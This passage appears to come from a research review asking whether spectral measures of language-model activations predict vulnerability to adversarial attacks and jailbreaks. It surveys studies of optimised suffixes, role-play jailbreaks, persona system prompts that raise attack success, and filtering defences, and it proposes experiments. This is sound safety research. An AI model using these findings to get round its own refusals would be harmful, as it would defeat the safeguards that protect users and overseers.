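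Fahradyan and colleagues think the large activations cause the drop in local complexity. A ReLU neuron with weights w and bias b switches where w·x + b = 0, and the distance from x to that boundary is

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖

Suppose w has length 1, b is zero, and x has one entry of 100 while its other entries together have length 10. If the weight on the large entry is 0.2, that entry contributes 20 to w·x. The other entries can cancel at most 9.8 of this, so x is at least 10.2 from the boundary. Without the large entry, x could be arbitrarily close to the boundary.

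This explains why fewer neurons switch, but not why the output would be less sensitive. A ReLU network is linear between switches, and a linear function can be arbitrarily steep.

Normalisation may be a better explanation, although the researchers' theory leaves it out. Suppose a hidden state has 4,096 entries of size 1, so its length is 64. Adding one activation of 1,000 raises the length to about 1,002. RMSNorm then divides every entry by a number about 16 times larger than before, which shrinks a perturbation of the other entries by the same factor. Later weights could grow to compensate, but if they don't, the model becomes less sensitive to such perturbations.

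The researchers also set the largest activations to zero in Pythia-160M:

| Activations set to zero | Accuracy without attack | Predictions unchanged under attack | Local complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | 6.6% | 2,483 |
| Six largest | 21.1% | 1.0% | 3,256 |
| Six at random | 40.6% | 6.1% | 2,518 |

Removing the largest activations made the predictions much less stable, but it also halved the accuracy. Normalisation could account for both. If the next layer was trained with a huge activation present, removing it makes the other activations far larger after normalisation than they were in training. A gentler test would replace each large activation with its average value. Fahradyan and colleagues cite earlier research in which this barely harmed performance, while setting the activations to zero harmed it a lot.

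The rise during pretraining is also weak evidence, because nearly everything about a model changes in that period. Accuracy under attack also tends to rise as a model learns, even if the model doesn't become smoother.

These results connect indirectly to effective rank. Fahradyan and colleagues cite a finding that massive activations make one direction dominate the hidden states in the middle layers, which lowers their entropy. Effective rank is the exponential of a similar entropy, so it may fall as Pythia becomes more robust. That would fit the idea that steeper spectra are safer, but the cited entropy describes the tokens of a single prompt, and one dominant direction hardly changes α.

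The Pythia models also have no safety training, so they have no refusals for an attacker to bypass. The experiment measured whether a small shift changes the next token, which may have little to do with whether a role-play prompt can jailbreak a chatbot.

### Three vision-language models

Only one study seems to have compared a spectrum with vulnerability across several large models, and it used the spectrum of the weights. In *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026) examined three models that accept both images and text. They asked each model to describe 100 photographs, then changed the photographs imperceptibly and compared the new descriptions with the old ones.

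They were interested in near-null directions, which a weight matrix shrinks almost to nothing. Information along such a direction is nearly lost at that layer. They counted the matrices outside the attention layers whose smallest singular value was below 0.001, and those whose largest was above 10. They also reported how much further a new attack of theirs reduced the similarity between descriptions than the best of six older attacks did:

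| Model | Smallest singular value below 0.001 | Largest singular value above 10 | Greatest extra loss in similarity of meaning | Greatest extra loss in shared wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 24.9% of matrices | 18.8% | 19.7% | 97.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 27.7% | 19.4% | 7.5% | 18.9% |
| Gemma 3 | 12.2% | 11.3% | 0.8% | 3.1% |

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues attribute Qwen2.5-VL's large losses to its proportion of near-null directions, which they say is the highest. But by their figures, LLaVA-1.5 has a larger share of matrices with a near-null direction. Gemma 3 has both the smallest share and the smallest extra loss.

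The count is also rough, because a matrix with one tiny singular value counts the same as a matrix with a thousand. The percentages therefore don't give the share of directions that are near-null. The models have the same order in the column for very large singular values, which other researchers already associate with sensitivity. Three models are too few to tell which kind of singular value matters, or whether either does.

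The extra loss doesn't measure a model's overall vulnerability. If an older attack had already ruined the model's descriptions, the new one could add very little loss, and the model would look robust in the last two columns. Comparing models by their total loss under the same attack would be better.

Even if near-null directions did predict vulnerability, that wouldn't show that α does. Near-null directions come from the spectra of weight matrices, while α measures spectral decay in representations. The smallest singular value of a matrix is a poor guide to how fast even the rest of that matrix's spectrum decays.

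Effective rank has the same ambiguity when researchers compute it from weights. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) cites research by Langenberg and colleagues in which adversarial training lowered the effective rank of the weights and a penalty favouring low rank improved adversarial robustness. In the paper's own experiments, however, networks with a higher effective rank in their attention and feed-forward layers withstood injected noise better. So whether a higher effective rank goes with more or less robustness may depend on the kind of disturbance.

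### Filtering activations by their spectrum

*EigenShield* (Darabi, Naik and colleagues, 2026) uses a covariance spectrum as a defence. It finds the main directions of variation in a model's embeddings, keeps those that seem both meaningful and stable under attack, and removes the rest from each new input.

To decide which directions are meaningful, they compare the spectrum with that of pure noise. If noise has variance σ² in each of p dimensions and we estimate its covariance from n examples, nearly all the eigenvalues fall between

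σ²(1 − √(p/n))² and σ²(1 + √(p/n))²

when p and n are large and p is smaller than n. With 4,096 dimensions and 15,000 examples, this range is 0.23σ² to 2.32σ². EigenShield treats eigenvalues above the range as signal. It then scores the corresponding directions by how stable they are under attack, and in the main experiments keeps the most stable three quarters.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the attack success rate fell from 55.6% to 4.2% on the standard jailbreak prompts and from 85.7% to 16.9% on optimised suffixes. The tests covered four language models and five vision-language models.

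Removing directions makes the tail of a spectrum as steep as possible, so this is arguably the closest thing to an intervention on a language model's spectrum. But Darabi and colleagues chose the directions partly for their stability under attack, so that choice alone could explain the benefit. A good control would keep the same number of directions but choose them without regard to stability. In Sanyal and colleagues' image classifier, projecting activations onto a few directions after training didn't improve robustness.

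The method also assumes a fairly clear boundary between signal and noise. If the spectrum follows a power law, the variance falls smoothly and there is no natural cutoff. Many useful directions may lie below whatever cutoff is chosen, as they seemed to in Li and colleagues' test on science questions, although that test filtered the last layer. If the filter removes them, a model may look safe only because it can no longer answer, and the attack success rate alone wouldn't show this.

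A toxicity classifier labelled the vision-language models' outputs as harmful or harmless. Such a classifier would label an incoherent answer harmless, and could do the same for a politely worded answer to a dangerous question. GPT-2, one of the four language models, has no safety training, so its fall from 82.3% to 5.8% shows less harmful output rather than resistance to jailbreaks in the usual sense.

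### Scores for individual prompts

Most internal measurements with a demonstrated link to attacks distinguish between inputs to one model. For example, Fay and colleagues' topological features separate normal from attacked activations but don't rank the six models by vulnerability.

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SALMAN*, tried to identify the prompts a model handles least stably before anyone attacks them. They represented each prompt by one vector from the first layer and one from the last, and connected similar prompts in a graph. For two neighbouring prompts p and q, they calculated

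γ = (distance between p and q at the last layer) / (distance at the first layer)

A prompt's score is the average of γ³ + γ⁻³ over its neighbours. A pair contributes 2 if the model preserves the distance exactly, and 8.125 if the model doubles or halves it. The score penalises a model for pushing similar prompts apart and for merging different ones. Smoothness concerns only the first, but merging could matter for jailbreaks if a harmful prompt ends up close to a harmless one.

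SALMAN predicted which texts' representations would change most after small edits better than a Jacobian did. The researchers edited sentences automatically and compared GPT-2's representations before and after. For film reviews, the average cosine similarity was 0.998 among the texts SALMAN rated most stable and 0.977 among those it rated least stable. A Jacobian-based ranking showed no useful difference, with averages of 0.9964 and 0.9965. On a second dataset, made up of sentence pairs, the gap between the groups was 0.015 for the Jacobian and 0.027 for SALMAN. One likely reason is that SALMAN compares texts a finite distance apart, while a derivative measures the effect of infinitesimal changes.

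The evidence on jailbreaks is more limited. From 520 harmful requests, the researchers selected the 1% with the worst scores, or about five requests. Attacks on these succeeded more often than attacks on a random 1%. With optimised suffixes, the success rate on the selected requests was 56% for Llama 2 7B and 48% for Llama 3 8B. One attempt on each of five requests can't produce these percentages, so they must combine repeated attempts, but the sample is still only about five requests.

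Rankings from one model also worked on others. Requests rated fragile using GPT-2 had a 40% attack success rate on Llama 3 8B, not far below the 48% for requests rated fragile using Llama 3 itself. This suggests that the score partly reflects properties of the requests themselves, which can't explain why one model is more vulnerable than another.

Khanna, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *AdversariaL attacK sAfety aLIgnment*, rank 21 models by how well their activations separate safe outputs from unsafe and jailbroken ones. The ranking has serious problems. It includes GPT-4 and Claude, whose hidden states aren't public, so it's unclear what their scores measure. The reported numbers also disagree with the formula. Under the formula, separation should be larger when two clusters are further apart relative to their spread, and the final score should fall as separation rises. But Khanna and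 colleagues report a separation of 0.31 for a pair of clusters they describe as well separated, and 2.51 for a pair they describe as entangled. With those numbers, the formula would rate the entangled pair as safer.

### The refusal direction and the system prompt

*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* tested a measurement tied more directly to refusal, the projection of the hidden state onto a refusal-related direction. It ran three kinds of attack on seven chat models, each under its default setting and under each of five system prompts that gave it a personality. This projection strongly predicted whether an attack would succeed, which fits the suffix experiments, where movement away from refusal was the best predictor.

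The system prompt can change attack success rates substantially, which is a problem for any predictor that assigns one number to a model. One attack's success rate on Llama 2 7B rose from 2% by default to 58% with a different personality. Another's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 54% to 2%. The weights and attack prompts stayed the same, and without an attack the models refused every harmful request. For each model, an α computed from plain web text would not change with the system prompt.

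A researcher could instead compute α with the system prompt in place, but that might still not predict attack success. The personality that raised Llama 2 7B's attack success rate by 56 percentage points under one attack raised it by 4 points under a second and left it unchanged under a third. If a system prompt only made the model more or less sensitive overall, we would expect the three rates to change by more similar amounts.

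A hidden state's projection onto the refusal direction is also less useful for predicting attack success in advance, because it has to be measured on the attacked prompt, which requires already having the attack. The projection can help explain or detect a jailbreak, but it can't replace running the attack the way α might if α predicted robustness.

### Predicting vulnerability from responses

*Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) predicts differences in attack success rate between models. The researchers sent the same prompts to 82 models from 24 providers and converted each response into a vector with a separate text-embedding model. They measured the distance between two models by how much their responses to the same prompts differed, then placed the models in an eight-dimensional space that roughly preserves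 these distances. They predicted a new model's attack success rate from the known rates of nearby models.

Three models had incomplete responses, which left 79 for the predictions. The true attack success rates came from 2,622 attack prompts. In each of 200 random splits, the method learned from 50 models and predicted the success rates of the other 29.

One test was to identify the most vulnerable quarter of the models. The score was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.25 for a random one. With 50 prompts per model, the response-based method scored 0.87. Combining it with the success rate on the same prompts raised the score to 0.94.

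Most of the benefit comes when there are few prompts. With five prompts, the response-based method scored 0.67, compared with 0.59 for counting successful attacks. Adding the information from other models reduced the average error in the predicted success rate by 0.052 with five prompts, but by only 0.003 with 50. This is expected because, if a model's true rate is 50%, an estimate from five independent attempts has a standard error of 22 percentage points, compared with 7 for an estimate from 50.

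These measurements all come from outside the models, but they set a standard for α. Anyone with access to a chatbot can send it 50 attack prompts, so α would have to predict attack success better than a small sample of ready-made attacks already does. Measuring α requires thousands of texts but no generated answers or judge, so it could still take less compute than a full evaluation with optimised attacks.

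When Helm and colleagues positioned the models using only harmless prompts, the predictions were about as accurate as with a typical category of harmful ones. This is encouraging for α because it shows that a model's behaviour on harmless input contains information about how easily it can be jailbroken. The reason could be that models from the same provider tend to answer in a similar style and have had similar safety training. To check for this, the researchers predicted each model's rate from the average of its provider's other models, and their own method did better than this for most categories of prompt. A study of α should include the same check.

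### Designing a direct test

A direct test would measure α and attack success in the same set of models with public weights. Every measurement of α should use the same texts, relative depth, token position and rule for choosing ranks. Each measurement should be taken before the learned scaling at the end of the network, since that scaling can change the spectrum without changing the model's behaviour.

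The attacks should include at least one that shifts embeddings slightly, as well as optimised suffixes and jailbreaks in ordinary language. The theory is about small changes, so if α predicts attack success because of smoothness, the correlation should be strongest for the embedding attack. If α predicted success only for role-play jailbreaks, we should suspect that it reflected differences in safety training.

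Attacks also must not be so strong that they defeat every model, because that leaves less variation in success rates for α to explain. Among Darabi and colleagues' four undefended language models, success rates ranged from 78% to 93% under the strongest attack but from 15% to 80% on a set of milder harmful inputs. Each attack should run with several system prompts and two judges. Helm and colleagues used a list of refusal phrases and a language model as judges, and the resulting rates had a correlation of 0.86 across models. That correlation is high, but not high enough to treat the two judges as interchangeable.

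Studies of these measurements also need to control for model size. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) tested 21 pretrained models on tasks they had to learn from examples in the prompt, with adversarial changes to the prompt. Models that couldn't do the task even without an attack had almost no robustness. Among those that could, robustness generally increased with size, though a Cerebras model with 1.3 billion parameters was less robust than one with 590 million.

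If size affects both α and robustness, it could produce most of the correlation between them. Suppose α has a correlation of 0.36 with robustness, size has a correlation of 0.5 with robustness, and size has a correlation of 0.6 with α. Controlling for size leaves

(0.36 − 0.5 × 0.6) / √((1 − 0.5²)(1 − 0.6²)) = 0.09

which is too small to be of much use.

Comparing checkpoints of the same model is the cleanest way to control for size, architecture and pretraining data. For each base model, researchers could fine-tune one copy to refuse harmful requests and another on a similar amount of data without refusals. A before-and-after comparison isn't enough, because preference training flattens the spectrum in any case. Researchers could then test whether the pairs with the largest difference in α also have the largest difference in attack success.

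α should then compete with other internal measurements. One would be the average push away from refusal under a fixed set of suffixes. Another could combine the Jacobian with the refusal direction. If J is the Jacobian of a hidden state with respect to the token embeddings and r is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, a small shift δ in the embeddings changes the projection onto r by about

rᵀJδ, which is at most ‖Jᵀr‖ × ‖δ‖

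‖Jᵀr‖ measures sensitivity in the direction that seems to matter most, while the full Jacobian combines it with sensitivity in thousands of others. If α predicts attack success only because steeper spectra go with a smaller ‖Jᵀr‖, α should add no predictive power once the analysis includes ‖Jᵀr‖.

### How many models it would take

For a correlation r, the approximate number of independent models needed is

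n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / artanh r)² + 3

where 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the correlation if it exists.

| True correlation (ignoring sign) | Independent models needed |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | about 305 |
| 0.20 | 194 |
| 0.36 | 59 |
| 0.50 | 30 |
| 0.70 | 14 |

Kong and colleagues found a correlation of 0.36 between α and robustness in image networks, or 0.16 when they chose the layer differently. A language study would need 59 models to detect the larger correlation and about 300 to detect the smaller one. The four models in the suffix study would be far too few, and 20 would be enough only to detect a correlation of about 0.6 or higher.

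These numbers assume that the models are independent, but models from one family tend to have similar spectra and similar safety training. Suppose the models come in families of four, and two models from the same family have a correlation of 0.7 in α and also in attack success. The required number then grows by a factor of roughly

1 + (4 − 1) × 0.7 × 0.7 = 2.47

which raises 59 to about 146. Using differences between paired checkpoints removes much of this problem, but the test would then need about 59 independent pairs.

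Noise in the measured attack success rates increases the number of models the test needs. Suppose the true success rates of different models average around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With 10 attack prompts per model, random error would reduce the observed correlation from 0.36 to 0.28, and the test would need 97 independent models. With 50 prompts per model, it would need 66.

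A first test could use Helm and colleagues' collection, which already has attack success rates for 79 models. The test would have to leave out closed models such as GPT-4o, and many of the rest share a provider. The remaining models might be enough to detect a strong correlation, but probably not one of 0.36.

### Changing the spectrum of a language model

A correlation still wouldn't show that the spectrum affects attack success. To test whether it does, researchers could fine-tune several copies of one chat model using Gerum and colleagues' penalty, |α − target|, with a different target for each copy, and repeat the experiment with several random seeds. They would also need control copies, fine-tuned with a penalty that changes the weights by a similar amount without changing α.

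The penalty is harder to apply to a language model than to a small image classifier, because each estimate of α needs more activation vectors than the layer has dimensions. If researchers use only the last token of each passage, a layer with 4,096 dimensions needs thousands of passages at every training step. Using every token gives 16,384 vectors from eight passages of 2,048 tokens, but these contain less information than 16,384 independent vectors because tokens in the same passage are related. Nassar and colleagues store the eigenvectors and update them only occasionally, which could reduce the computation.

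Before the attacks, the copies should refuse plain harmful requests equally often and perform equally well on ordinary tasks. Otherwise, attacks might fail only because the penalty had damaged the model, or succeed because it had weakened the safety training, and either result could be wrongly credited to the spectrum. If attack success still changed with the target, and didn't change under the control penalty, the spectrum would be a plausible cause. Measuring how far attacks push each copy away from refusal would then show whether the penalty worked by making the model harder to push or in some other way.
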